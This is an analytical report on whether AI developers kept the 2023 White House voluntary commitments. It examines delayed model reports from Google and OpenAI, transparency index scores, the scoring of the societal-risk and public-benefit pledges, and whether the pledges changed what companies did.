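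Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, "including one coming soon". When Google updated the card on 9 May, the opening note no longer mentioned the separate reports. The technical report did appear, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025) directs readers to it in the version of 27 June, three months after the public began using the model.

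This policy ties the detailed report to general availability, so Google could again postpone one for as long as it labels a model a preview, however many people are using it. Google had also delayed results before. Thomas Woodside, another critic of the card, pointed out that Google had last published dangerous-capability test results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Google had also just announced a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without a report, and said one was "coming soon".

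British lawmakers took up the complaint in August and accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. The company replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had rigorously checked Gemini 2.5, according to Fortune (2025). The dispute was about publishing a report on the model, which is a separate duty from testing it.

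### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google's card appeared. At first it offered the model only to developers, through its API. OpenAI did not publish a system card and did not plan to. A spokesperson said this was because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

OpenAI gave a fuller argument a month later, when the model reached ChatGPT. It said that GPT-4.1 brought no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) and no new ways of interacting with the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. OpenAI also said that GPT-4.1 did not surpass its o3 model in intelligence, though it released o3 after GPT-4.1.

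The pledge does not mention modalities or ways of interacting. It turns on the July scope clause, and so on which date the clause's "current industry frontier" refers to:

- **The frontier of April 2025.** GPT-4.1 falls outside the pledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available, and OpenAI itself claimed only that GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests, mainly in programming.
- **The frontier of July 2023.** GPT-4.1 almost certainly falls inside it. The July text names GPT-4 as part of the frontier, and OpenAI claimed large gains over GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4. In its comparisons, paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 80% of the time.

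The July clause compares new models with "any currently released models", which more naturally means the models available when a new one comes out. On that reading, OpenAI did not break the pledge with GPT-4.1. The September text, which did not clearly bind OpenAI, would probably have excused GPT-4.1 too, because OpenAI already had stronger models of its own. OpenAI therefore has a better defence than Google based on the wording, even though Google eventually published a full report and OpenAI refused to write one.

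The missing information still mattered to users, such as a developer building a public chatbot on GPT-4.1 in April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported in May that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, which put it behind the smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.1 scored much higher, 0.96, on jailbreak prompts collected from people.

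By then, OpenAI had opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to publish its internal safety results more often, according to TechCrunch. This is an improvement because the hub can cover models that get no system card. But scores alone leave out much of what companies pledged to report, such as suitable uses and a discussion of societal risks.

OpenAI itself decides which of its models are frontier models and so deserve a full report. Its *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5.4, in an entry dated 5 March 2026, as "a single frontier model" that combines the company's advances in reasoning, coding and agentic work. OpenAI could therefore hardly argue, as it did for GPT-4.1, that the model is not a frontier model and needs no full report. The entry mostly promotes the model's abilities with spreadsheets, presentations and web research, which is the kind of reporting that companies already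 did well in 2024.

Nolan and Kahn found other examples of weak reporting in early 2025. OpenAI had released Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, weeks before publishing the tool's system card, and critics had faulted Meta's report on Llama 4 as too short and not detailed enough. Bankston thought companies that could not meet "even their most basic safety and transparency commitments" were releasing models too quickly. He wanted lawmakers to impose transparency requirements that companies could not avoid.

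### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which Wang and colleagues modelled their study, tracks disclosure over several years. It covers how developers build a model, what the model is like, and how people use it.

| Edition | Developers | Average score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
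| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same 100 indicators, but developers sent in reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Revised indicators; four companies new to the index |

Average scores rose sharply and then fell sharply, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that earlier progress "has deteriorated". However, changes in the method and in the companies scored make it hard to measure how much transparency itself changed. Some of the 21-point rise in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* probably came from asking companies directly for information, which let them disclose things they had never published. The 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, adding some on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. It was also the first to score Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, none of which signed the 2023 commitments, so these companies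 have no earlier scores for comparison.

Tracking a single company's score avoids the problem of a changing group of companies, but the indicators still changed. In the first edition, Meta's Llama 2 ranked first of the ten models and Amazon's Titan Text ranked last, with 12 points (the full ranking is in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Mistral, a French developer that never signed the White House commitments, fell even further, from 55 to 18. The average fell by only 18 points, so tougher indicators are unlikely to fully explain either drop. Meta had signed the commitments, so its drop also suggests that signing did not guarantee steady disclosure.

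Stanford HAI attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide pressures. But the kind of customer seems to matter too. The 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four developers that sell mainly to other businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

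The index is only a rough guide to whether companies kept the sixth pledge. A signatory could publish every report it promised in 2023 and still get a poor score, because the index covers much that companies never promised to publish. One of its original indicators, for example, is whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. In 2025 companies were most secretive about their training data and the computing power they used for training, and the pledge doesn't require them to disclose either.

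## Research on societal risks and work for public benefit

In the seventh pledge, companies promised to "prioritize research on societal risks", including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. In the eighth and last, they promised to use advanced AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, to support training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology. Neither pledge specifies a sum of money, a number of staff or a share of computing power, so even a company that runs just one free course can claim to have kept its promise.

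The word "prioritize" implies that a company should be giving up something else, such as work on more capable models, for research on bias. To check this, an assessor would need to know what the company spends on each. Wang and colleagues have no indicator for spending, and none of the reasons they give for their scores on the seventh pledge includes a budget. Their averages, 55% for the seventh pledge and 35% for the eighth, therefore measure how many kinds of activity companies could document, not how much they did.

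| Indicator | Companies with the point, of 16 | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety teams | 2 | Description of what the team may do |
| Safety research | 12 | Papers or free safety tools |
| Privacy | 10 | Research, tools or an account of how the company handles personal data |
| Protecting children | 11 | Partnership with a child-protection group |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 9 | Project in health, energy or climate |
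| Training for students and workers | 8 | Free courses or grants |
| Helping citizens understand AI | 0 | None accepted |

### Trust and safety teams

Google and Inflection were the only companies to pass on trust and safety teams. Both had published what their teams were allowed to do, but the reasons given for their points don't mention the teams' staffing or funding. The study has two versions of this criterion, and neither company should have passed under the stricter one, which requires both resources and authority.

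There is also little evidence that the teams have authority. Google's team carries out ethics reviews before launches, but that doesn't show it can stop one. Inflection's evidence is a policy from 2023. Inflection's founder, Mustafa Suleyman, later left for Microsoft, as MIT Technology Review noted, so the policy can't show what the safety team could still do at the end of 2024.

Salesforce probably came closest to showing that it had committed resources, because it had paid for user-research staff to concentrate on trust and responsible AI, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it empowered a trust and safety team. They also gave no point to Adobe for an AI ethics engineering team, to Scale AI for a new safety and evaluation lab, or to Amazon for training its employees on fairness and privacy. These zeros are defensible, because a team's name doesn't show that it has any authority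 within the company.

A larger weakness is that the indicator can hardly detect when a company cuts back this work. A company that describes a powerful team, earns the point and then cuts the team in half would keep the point unless it announced the cut itself. Former employees have described what such scores leave out. Among them, David Evan Harris described the loss of his old teams at Meta, and Jan Leike described OpenAI's priorities when he resigned.

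Neither account would have changed the scores for trust and safety teams, because Meta and OpenAI already had zero. Leike's complaint is more relevant to the pledge as a whole, whose headline is about a company's priorities, but it is one person's view.

Staff numbers would be better evidence than a company's description or a resignation letter. A company could publish how many people worked on trust and safety when it signed and in each year afterwards. It would also need to explain any reorganisation, because the headcount may stay the same when a company closes a safety team and moves its members to product groups. The members may lose their independence, or their new colleagues may take safety more seriously, and outsiders can't tell which from the announcement.

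### Safety research, and why Adobe's work did not count

To earn the point for safety research, a company had to produce research or develop tools for safeguards and safety tests. Twelve companies did, in quite different ways:

- Scale AI built a benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for safety evaluation.
- Nvidia released a free toolkit for building safer chatbots, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also released safety tools.
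- Salesforce published research on evaluating language models and a free library for auditing them.
- Cohere gave research grants through its scholars programme.
- Anthropic described its research directions, which include working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

OpenAI received its point for the Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling dangerous abilities in its models. The framework is a company policy and not obviously research, so it doesn't support the point well. OpenAI probably deserves the point anyway, because it also publishes safety research.

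Adobe scored zero, although the researchers had found a 2024 survey of bias and fairness in large language models that they attributed to the company. They wrote that they did not consider fairness research to be AI safety research. Yet the headline of the seventh pledge lists "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination" before privacy and does not mention safety research. None of the four indicators covers bias, so the survey could earn points only if it counted as safety research.

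The White House text gives some support to a narrow meaning of "AI safety research". In the first pledge, companies also promise to advance such research, giving as examples understanding how AI systems make decisions and making them harder to misuse. The same pledge lists bias separately, as a societal risk. The researchers therefore had reason to separate bias research from safety research, but bias research then needed its own indicator, because it is the most explicit promise in the seventh pledge.

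The researchers also don't seem to have kept to the narrow meaning. They gave Apple a point, citing a paper on making language models produce less toxic text, a topic about as far from weapons and hacking as fairness is. Apple's paper proposes a technique while Adobe's reviews the work of others, but the researchers did not give that difference as their reason.

Adobe probably should have received credit for this commitment. One more point would raise its score on this pledge from 25% to 50% and its total from 37% to 40%. The larger problem is that a company could get full marks for "societal risk research" without studying bias.

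### Privacy and the protection of children

For the privacy point, a company's efforts had to reduce risks from what people type into a language model or from the storage of their data. Amazon had done research on generating text privately, and IBM had released free privacy tools for developers. Salesforce had software that removes some personal information from prompts before they reach a model.

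OpenAI's evidence was a document about how it tries to limit personal information in its training data and its models' answers. The document is useful to customers, but describing how a company handles its own data is very different from prioritizing research on privacy. Palantir's point fits the criterion even less well. It was based on a privacy and civil liberties team and a series of articles about building privacy into software, and the stated reason doesn't connect either of them to prompts or stored user data.

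Meta is one of the few companies for which there is evidence of change over time. Wang and colleagues write that it had "grown their privacy teams substantially" but give no numbers, so it is unclear how much the teams grew or whether they kept pace with the company's AI business.

The indicator on children covers only child sexual abuse material. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that protecting children could also mean monitoring how young children use language models, but a company can meet their criterion without doing so.

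Seven of the eleven passing companies, including Meta, earned the point at least partly for partnerships with Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit. Of the other four, Adobe checks files against databases of known abuse images, Anthropic reports such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, Palantir has a partnership with the same center, and Salesforce belonged to a technology task force. The source the researchers cite for Salesforce is from 2019, four years before the company signed the commitments.

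For Microsoft, the only source is an announcement that it was joining child-safety commitments organised by the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The scoring study, which Rishi Bommasani co-wrote, gives the point for such partnerships without requiring the evidence of reduced risk that he had asked for in 2024. That may have been the only practical choice, because all sixteen companies might have failed if they had needed to prove an effect.

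### Where support ends and sales begin

Wang and colleagues did not accept funding alone as meeting the first part of the eighth pledge. A company had to deploy its main models, collaborate closely or share resources to address a fundamental and widely recognised problem, and its motive had to be public benefit "rather than commercial gain".

Amazon provides services to businesses that build generative AI for developing drugs and making better use of energy. It failed because the researchers considered these services commercial by nature rather than a proactive effort to support research on society's greatest challenges.

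Amazon has a decent case on the wording alone. In the pledge's headline, companies commit to "develop and deploy" AI that helps with such challenges, and renting AI to a drug developer counts as deploying it. The pledge does not require companies to work for free, and a better cancer drug helps patients just as much if its developer paid Amazon full price.

But if ordinary sales count, the pledge requires almost nothing. Any large cloud company is likely to have customers in medicine and energy, and it would serve them without the pledge. "Support" also suggests help beyond what the customer has paid for. The researchers' distinction is the better reading, though they can apply it only if they know who paid for what.

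The assessors apparently didn't always know whether a company's partners were paying customers. Palantir earned the point for a partnership with Tree Energy Solutions to use its software in the move to green energy. OpenAI earned it for work with Color Health to speed up cancer patients' access to treatment. Nvidia earned it for partnerships in diagnosis, healthcare delivery and climate modelling. In explaining these points, the assessors didn't state whether the partners were paying customers. If they were, it is hard to see how they differ from Amazon's.

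Without those three points, only six companies would pass and the average for the whole pledge would fall from 35% to 29%. If Amazon got the point too, the average would rise to about 38%.

Some other cases are much clearer because the company provided something it could have sold. Microsoft's philanthropic programme, AI for Health, supports researchers working on global health. Salesforce supports nonprofits that build AI tools for climate problems. IBM committed technology and services worth $30 million to improving water management.

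Assessors might judge companies more fairly by counting only what they gave beyond what a paying customer would have received, such as free computing, staff time or data. Amazon could then earn credit for giving cancer researchers a large discount, while Palantir would get none for a contract at its normal price. Companies would have to publish the terms of such projects, but they could do so without disclosing anything dangerous.

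The rule that funding alone does not count is also questionable. The commitment is to "support research and development", and a grant to a university cancer laboratory does that on any ordinary reading. The researchers accepted funding as support for education, so a company could earn a point by paying for an AI course but not by paying for AI research on cancer.

Wang and colleagues also had to decide which problems were great enough. Cohere supported Aya, a project to make AI work in more languages. They called this "highly commendable" but gave Cohere no point, because multilingual AI did not seem comparable to the challenges listed in the pledge. Scale AI got the point for a partnership on international security with CSIS, a Washington think tank. Both decisions are subjective, because the pledge introduces its examples with "such as", which leaves the list open. Someone who can't use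 a health chatbot because it doesn't work in their language might rank the two projects differently.

### Anthropic's zero and the courses that counted

Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI all scored 0% on the eighth pledge. Anthropic was the only member of the Frontier Model Forum to score no points on it. Two points on this pledge would have put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, at the top of the study.

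Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic a zero for helping to address society's greatest challenges because they found no relevant evidence. This zero is more informative than one for security because companies have little reason to hide good works. The researchers suggest that the reasons for secrecy are weaker here, although commercial interests may still play some part. If Anthropic had been running a large programme for public benefit by the end of 2024, it would probably have publicised it. Hospitals or laboratories may still have used its models for such work, since sales to them would not have counted.

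Anthropic offered courses on using Claude, its AI model, but the researchers did not count them toward the commitment on education because the courses did not specifically address students, workers or a wider public. The researchers treated Stability AI's guides to its own models similarly. This seems right, since a lesson in using a company's product is partly marketing.

Other decisions on education are less even. Two pairs of companies had similar programmes but got different results:

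- OpenAI earned the point for free AI training for schoolteachers, developed with the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Nvidia got none for a certification programme for educators, because it did not target workers or the broader public. A course for schoolteachers doesn't obviously do so either.
- Meta earned the point for a free deep-learning course. Cohere got none for its LLM University, because the researchers considered it to be for people who already had technical backgrounds. A course on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI models, presumably suits much the same people.

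The criterion requires programmes to be open to all students and workers, whatever their technical training. OpenAI and Meta should probably have lost their points if this is read strictly, and Nvidia and Cohere should have gained points if it is read leniently. Meta's points for education and for its climate change work with Carnegie Mellon University also both rest on articles from 2022, before the pledge existed.

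### Whether nobody helped citizens understand AI

No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Several had tried something that sounds relevant, but the researchers rejected every attempt:

| Company | What it did | Why it earned no point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an AI system | Collected views but did not teach |
| Meta | Held a forum where randomly chosen people discussed rules for chatbots | Collected views but did not teach |
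| Microsoft | Hosted a series with the comedian Trevor Noah on AI and global problems | One-off, not sustained |
| OpenAI | Launched a $2 million fund with Microsoft for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities | Described as covering AI's capabilities only |
| Scale AI | Published rankings of AI models | Did not directly teach the public |

The zeros for Anthropic and Meta are fair. Both companies asked members of the public what AI should be allowed to do. Such consultations are worthwhile, but they mainly inform the company. Participants may have learned something, but consulting about a thousand people would contribute very little to public understanding in a country the size of the United States.

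The decision on the fund is much harsher. OpenAI and Microsoft set it up to promote AI education and literacy, and the researchers rejected it because its description mentioned understanding AI's capabilities but not AI's nature, limitations and impact. But it would be hard to teach voters that AI can fake a candidate's voice, for instance, without teaching them anything about its impact. The explanation of Microsoft's score doesn't mention the fund.

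The pledge doesn't require one programme to cover all four subjects either. A company could explain how models work in a school course and warn about fake videos in an advertising campaign. Without some standard, a single blog post might have been enough to meet the pledge, but the researchers chose a demanding one.

They also counted some programmes only as training for students and workers. Amazon's free courses deal with safe and responsible AI, so they must cover some of AI's limitations. Adobe's programme and Salesforce's grants to school districts both include AI literacy. Students and workers are also citizens, so a good AI literacy course could reasonably have earned both points.

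OpenAI and Microsoft should probably have passed, and perhaps one or two of the companies with literacy courses should have too. Passing OpenAI and Microsoft alone would raise the average for the eighth pledge from 35% to 40%. The zero shows that no company had documented a lasting programme that taught the general public about AI as a whole, but not that all sixteen did nothing to help people understand it.

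### What would show an increase

A few of the programmes include figures, so they are easier to check than most of the evidence on these two pledges. IBM said it would train two million people in AI by 2026. Amazon aimed to give AI skills training to two million people by 2025, and Adobe aimed to reach 30 million learners by 2030 with AI literacy, content creation and digital marketing skills. IBM's $30 million for water projects and the $2 million education fund are the only dollar amounts in the evidence for the eighth pledge.

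All of these are targets or contributions, not results. Adobe's figure of 30 million people covers marketing skills as well as AI, and it could include people who watch one short video. A company can value donated services at the price it would charge a customer, so IBM's $30 million may have cost it much less.

Even meeting a target doesn't show that a company did more than before. To show that, the company would have to publish how many people it trained in the year before it signed, and count them the same way each year afterwards. Completed courses would be a better measure than enrolments, and a short test before and after the course would be better still.

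The most useful baseline for research on societal risks would be its share of a company's total AI research budget. If a company doubled its spending on bias and privacy research between 2023 and 2026 but increased its total AI research budget tenfold, the share going to societal risks would fall by four-fifths. The company could truthfully report an increase in spending, but it would be hard to call that research a priority.

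## Whether the commitments changed what companies did

A company can keep a pledge by doing something it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues counted OpenAI's bug bounty towards the fourth pledge, but OpenAI launched it in April 2023, three months before signing the commitments, so the pledge can't have caused it. The assessments mostly compare what companies did with what they had promised. To tell whether the promises had an effect, an assessor would also need to know what the companies would have done without them.

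In 2024, Rishi Bommasani questioned whether the commitments had changed what companies did, speaking to MIT Technology Review. This doubt is one reason Wang and colleagues want companies to report on their progress after signing.

### The view that companies promised what they already did

Some commentators thought from the start that the commitments mostly described what companies were already doing. Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI judged in *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* that all of them except the one on watermarks were fairly easy to fulfil, and that some companies might be able to say they already did. Many established companies had independent parties test their systems, and some published papers on the risks of their research. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, wrote in the New York Times that many of the commitments matched precautions the companies were already taking.

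The law firm Slaughter and May made the same point about red-teaming. It also asked whether the commitments on public reports would make companies release more than they were happy to. Several already released some information about their models and held back the rest, citing competition and safety. Whether a pledge makes companies do more than they are happy to is a good test for most of the commitments, because a company is unlikely to change its plans for a promise it can keep without giving anything up.

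The companies also had a motive for choosing easy promises. DeepLearning.AI noted that growing calls for regulation gave them "ample incentive" to accept voluntary limits while they tried to shape future laws. Administration officials worked out the terms in consultation with the companies' leaders, who were unlikely to agree to commitments they expected to miss.

### The view that the commitments spread good practice

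A promise to do what some companies already do can still be useful. If three leading developers red-team their models and twelve other companies don't, a common pledge might bring the twelve up to the same standard. It might also make the practice harder for the leaders to drop later.

Supporters also credit the commitments with influencing later policy. Transformer reported that Shannon Kellogg of Amazon called them a foundation for work with governments. The White House described them as complementing Japan's leadership of the G7's work on AI, Britain's AI safety summit and India's chairing of an international AI partnership. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was a more guarded supporter. In July 2023, he told the progressive news site Common Dreams that the content of the commitments was "a bit of a mixed bag", but he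 thought voluntary efforts helped show that adding guardrails was not "the end of the world or even the end of innovation".

Kellogg's remark is about policy, so it doesn't show that Amazon or any other company built or tested a product differently. The commitments probably influenced what went into Biden's October 2023 executive order, but there would very likely have been an order without them. The order expanded on the commitments, according to MIT Technology Review. But the White House announcement quoted by CNAS shows that the administration was already drafting an order when the first companies signed, and Biden promised more executive action at the signing event, according to a press pool report kept by the American Presidency Project (2023).

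The claim that the pledges spread good practice is easier to check, and the evidence for it is weak. If the pledges had brought other companies up to the leaders' standard, the ten signatories outside the Frontier Model Forum should have scored well, but by the end of 2024 they had earned only 17% of the available points for red-teaming and 10% for outside reporting. Some may have improved without publishing anything about it, but most had not documented practices that OpenAI had made public before anyone signed.

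### What began before July 2023 and what came after

| Date | Practice | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Adobe, Microsoft and others found C2PA, the provenance standards group | 5, watermarks and provenance |
| March 2023 | OpenAI publishes a system card for GPT-4 that describes red-teaming by outside experts | 1, red-teaming; 6, public reports |
| April 2023 | OpenAI opens a bug bounty that excludes model safety problems | 4, outside reporting |
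| May 2023 | The White House announces a public red-teaming event for that summer | 1 |
| **21 July 2023** | **The first seven companies sign** | **All eight** |
| 26 July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Frontier Model Forum | 2, information sharing |
| August 2023 | The red-teaming event takes place at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas | 1 |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy | 1; 3, weight security |
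| October 2023 | Google and Microsoft offer bounties for flaws in their generative AI | 4 |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic sign agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | 2 |
| August 2024 | Anthropic expands its model safety bounty to universal jailbreaks | 4 |
| March 2025 | Forum members sign an agreement to share information on risks | 2 |

The early rows support the view that the commitments ratified existing practices in red-teaming, reports and provenance, since at least one company that later signed had a serious version of each practice before July 2023.

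The DEF CON event supports that view. It took place three weeks after the first companies signed, but the White House had already announced it in May. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned their points for outside testing under the first pledge by taking part, a month before they signed in September.

It is harder to tell whether the commitments led to the Frontier Model Forum. Four competitors can hardly have conceived, negotiated and launched an industry body in the five days after signing, so they must have been planning it while they discussed the commitments with the White House. The promise to "establish or join a forum" may have prompted the plan, or the White House may have written the promise to fit an existing plan, and the dates are compatible with both explanations.

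21 July is also a doubtful dividing line, because the administration had been pressing the chief executives since early May and companies may have started to change their practices during the talks. *Summer of AI Action*, a list compiled by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, includes another White House announcement, from 23 May, of a new federal plan for AI research and a request for comments on AI risks. If companies were responding to this general pressure, the commitments are partly a record of its effect and not a separate cause of the changes.

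The clearest change after the signing was in bug bounties. Within about three months, Google and Microsoft were paying people who reported some flaws specific to generative AI, and Anthropic later paid for reports of jailbreaks. But Google had only opened its first chatbot to the public in March 2023, so it had little reason to offer such a bounty much earlier.

### Three comparisons

Nobody scored the signatories on the thirty indicators in early 2023, so the simplest test for an effect, a full comparison of the same companies before and after they signed, is impossible. Even with those scores, it would be hard to separate the effect of the pledges from that of other changes at these companies, most of which grew enormously.

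Anthropic's record on the eighth pledge shows why it is hard to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. At the end of 2024, the company scored zero on work for public benefit and education. By July 2026 it listed a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation, a fellowship programme with an initial $150 million commitment, and a scheme to bring AI tools and training to more than 100,000 educators. A scorer using the same criteria would probably now give it at least one point. But these programmes came long after Anthropic signed the pledge, when it was far richer. In the notes beside them, Anthropic names the G7 code of conduct and a business pledge made in Seoul as the related commitments. The White House pledge could also have played a part, but the page contains no evidence that it did.

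The companies that signed in July 2023 scored well above those that signed in September, but this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of signing because both groups had signed. If Wang and colleagues are right that the commitments already suited the first group's businesses better, its high scores mostly reflect which companies helped shape the pledges.

Apple might offer a better test in this group, because it signed a year after the others. A researcher could score its public documents as they stood in July 2024 and again fifteen months later, then do the same for the September signatories from the date they signed. This would at least compare companies the same length of time after signing. But with only one late signatory, the result could easily reflect Apple's own habits, and Apple is known for secrecy.

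The most informative comparison would be between signatories and similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, so the evidence comes from narrower studies, and it doesn't favour the pledges:

- Midjourney, Runway and xAI marked their AI-made images in the Maastricht researchers' audit, as the five signatories in the sample did.
- On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Meta's score fell sharply after it signed, as did that of Mistral, which didn't sign.
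- In May 2026 xAI reached a testing agreement with the US government at the same time as Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported, although only Google and Microsoft had made the 2023 pledge on sharing information.

These companies are imperfect controls. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, so it had no earlier practices to compare. FedScoop could not establish whether the White House had asked xAI to sign, which matters because a company that refuses to sign may differ from one that was never asked. Both xAI and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so from then on they had made similar promises.

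If the commitments set a successful norm, it may also have spread to companies that hadn't signed, leaving no difference to measure. This may have happened with image marking. But this explanation could be used to excuse any result, so it needs separate evidence that the other companies were copying the signatories. Anyone could improve on the present comparison fairly easily by applying the thirty indicators to xAI, Mistral and a few others, since the method uses only public documents.

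### Other reasons companies had to act

The October 2023 executive order is the hardest rival explanation to rule out because it overlapped with the commitments for so long. It was in force for about 14 of the 17 months between the first signatures and the scoring study's cut-off, and it placed duties on some of the same companies. According to MIT Technology Review, White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson thanked companies in 2024 for progress that she described as coming on top of what the order required, but she didn't explain how to separate the effects of the commitments from those of the order.

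Later voluntary promises also make it hard to tell what the White House commitments changed. Nine of the sixteen signatories also made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and Anthropic writes of "considerable overlap" between the core requirements of the frameworks it has joined. A new safety policy from one of these companies could therefore count as progress on several promises at once. The White House commitments may have contributed to some of the later agreements, and so indirectly to any changes those agreements caused, but nobody has measured by how much.

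Laws have become more important over time, as Anthropic's statements show. In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that it didn't provide image outputs, which are what developers most commonly watermark, and that it was following technical developments in the field. By July 2026 it wrote that it was "preparing for compliance with applicable laws by the relevant legal deadlines". In December 2025 it had also published a framework for complying with California's SB 53. The framework covers how Anthropic tests for dangerous abilities, protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. It overlaps with the first three pledges, but Anthropic wrote it to satisfy regulators.

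Companies could already see such laws coming in July 2023. DeepLearning.AI pointed out that month that China had issued rules on labelling AI-made media in January and that the European Parliament had passed its draft of the AI Act in June. A company planning to sell an image generator in several countries had reason to work on marking its output, whether or not it had made a commitment to the White House.

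Companies had an obvious commercial motive to protect their model weights from theft, since the weights are among their most expensive assets. Government officials had also briefed leading AI companies on cybersecurity before the commitments, according to the White House adviser Anne Neuberger, whom Ee and O'Brien cite. Those briefings dealt with the same threat as the third pledge and may well have been more useful to security teams than the pledge's three sentences of general promises.

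Competition can help or hinder voluntary commitments. Business customers may demand better information about a model before they buy it, but a company that takes longer over safety can lose customers to a faster rival. Harris (2024), the former Meta employee, said in Senate testimony that when Facebook voluntarily tried to reduce viral videos on its platforms in 2018, TikTok "happily stepped into" the gap. He said Facebook and Instagram were now trying to win back viewers with much the same kind of video. He called the White House commitments a positive step but not enough.

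His example involved one company acting alone. A joint promise by the main competitors should suffer less from this problem, which is one of the better arguments for having the White House organise it. But a joint promise works only if each company can see that the others are keeping it, and the 2023 commitments gave them no way to check.

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 was a rough test of how much companies' behavior depended on pressure from the White House. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution predicted to FedScoop that companies would give compliance and safety a lower priority. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought they were unlikely to stop investing in most of the areas the commitments covered. He seems to have been more accurate about testing and bounties, which continued and in some cases grew. The late or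 missing public reports of spring 2025 give Turner Lee's prediction some support, although companies had published incomplete reports under Biden too.

By 2026 the administration was asking for more access to models. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies agreed to a new voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Anyone who assesses information sharing after that date will have to credit much of it to the new framework.

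### What companies have said about their reasons

The most direct evidence would be a company document showing that a team started a practice because of a pledge. Google came close to providing one publicly in October 2023, when its security team gave details of its bounty for attacks on generative AI and presented the programme as part of carrying out the White House commitments. Google has an interest in making its promises look effective, and it already ran large bounties for its other products, so it might well have added AI eventually. But its statement, made three months after it signed, is one of the few that connect a particular change to a particular pledge.

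OpenAI said it had tested GPT-4o extensively to comply with the commitments, but this is less convincing evidence of a change because it had already tested GPT-4 with outside experts before the commitments existed. Inflection cited the commitments in 2023 but still had no outside testers in place more than a year later. The pledge seems to have led it to make another promise, but not to arrange outside testing in that time.

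FedScoop found some evidence that the commitments had pushed companies to be open about their progress, and pointed to updates from Google in 2023 and Salesforce in 2024. This is probably the safest claim of an effect, because companies couldn't have reported progress on commitments they hadn't made. It is also a small claim, because a company can improve its product for customers and later list the improvement under a pledge.

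In the remarks that journalists quoted, Patterson and the White House adviser Ben Buchanan spoke about companies keeping their promises, but neither named a practice that had begun because of a commitment, even though government officials had reason to claim such an effect. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that the commitments were broad and not "game-changing".

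Internal records could settle, in at least some cases, whether a commitment changed what a company did. A budget request for a bounty that cites the fourth pledge would be good evidence, especially if the company had turned down a similar request before July 2023. Tim Fist of CNAS proposed at the time that companies should have ways to prove they had adequately met particular commitments, because in security, doing something on paper is very different from doing it well enough to reduce the risk. Dated proof would also have helped to show whether companies acted because of the commitments.

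### The page that Anthropic took down and put back

In March 2025, the Midas Project found text missing from Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a page the company had created to track its voluntary commitments and had originally named for that purpose. The missing text included promises to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech.

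The timing of the removal looked political. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order in January and told federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias", and several technology companies were removing language about diversity from their websites. Jack Clark called the removal unintentional and wrote that it "isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix.

His explanation is plausible. Anthropic had left up its promises on AI-made sexual images, which also came from Biden's White House, and a company trying to hide its links with the previous administration might have been expected to remove those too. The fix also appeared in the hub's version of 28 August 2025, where Anthropic listed the 2023 commitments fourth among eight sets of voluntary promises. It now offers archived copies of the hub going back to January 2025, which makes any later deletion easier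 to trace.

Anthropic removed its public acknowledgement of the commitments, but there is no evidence that it tested less or shared less while the text was missing. If its practices continued, that fits the view that they didn't depend much on the pledges.

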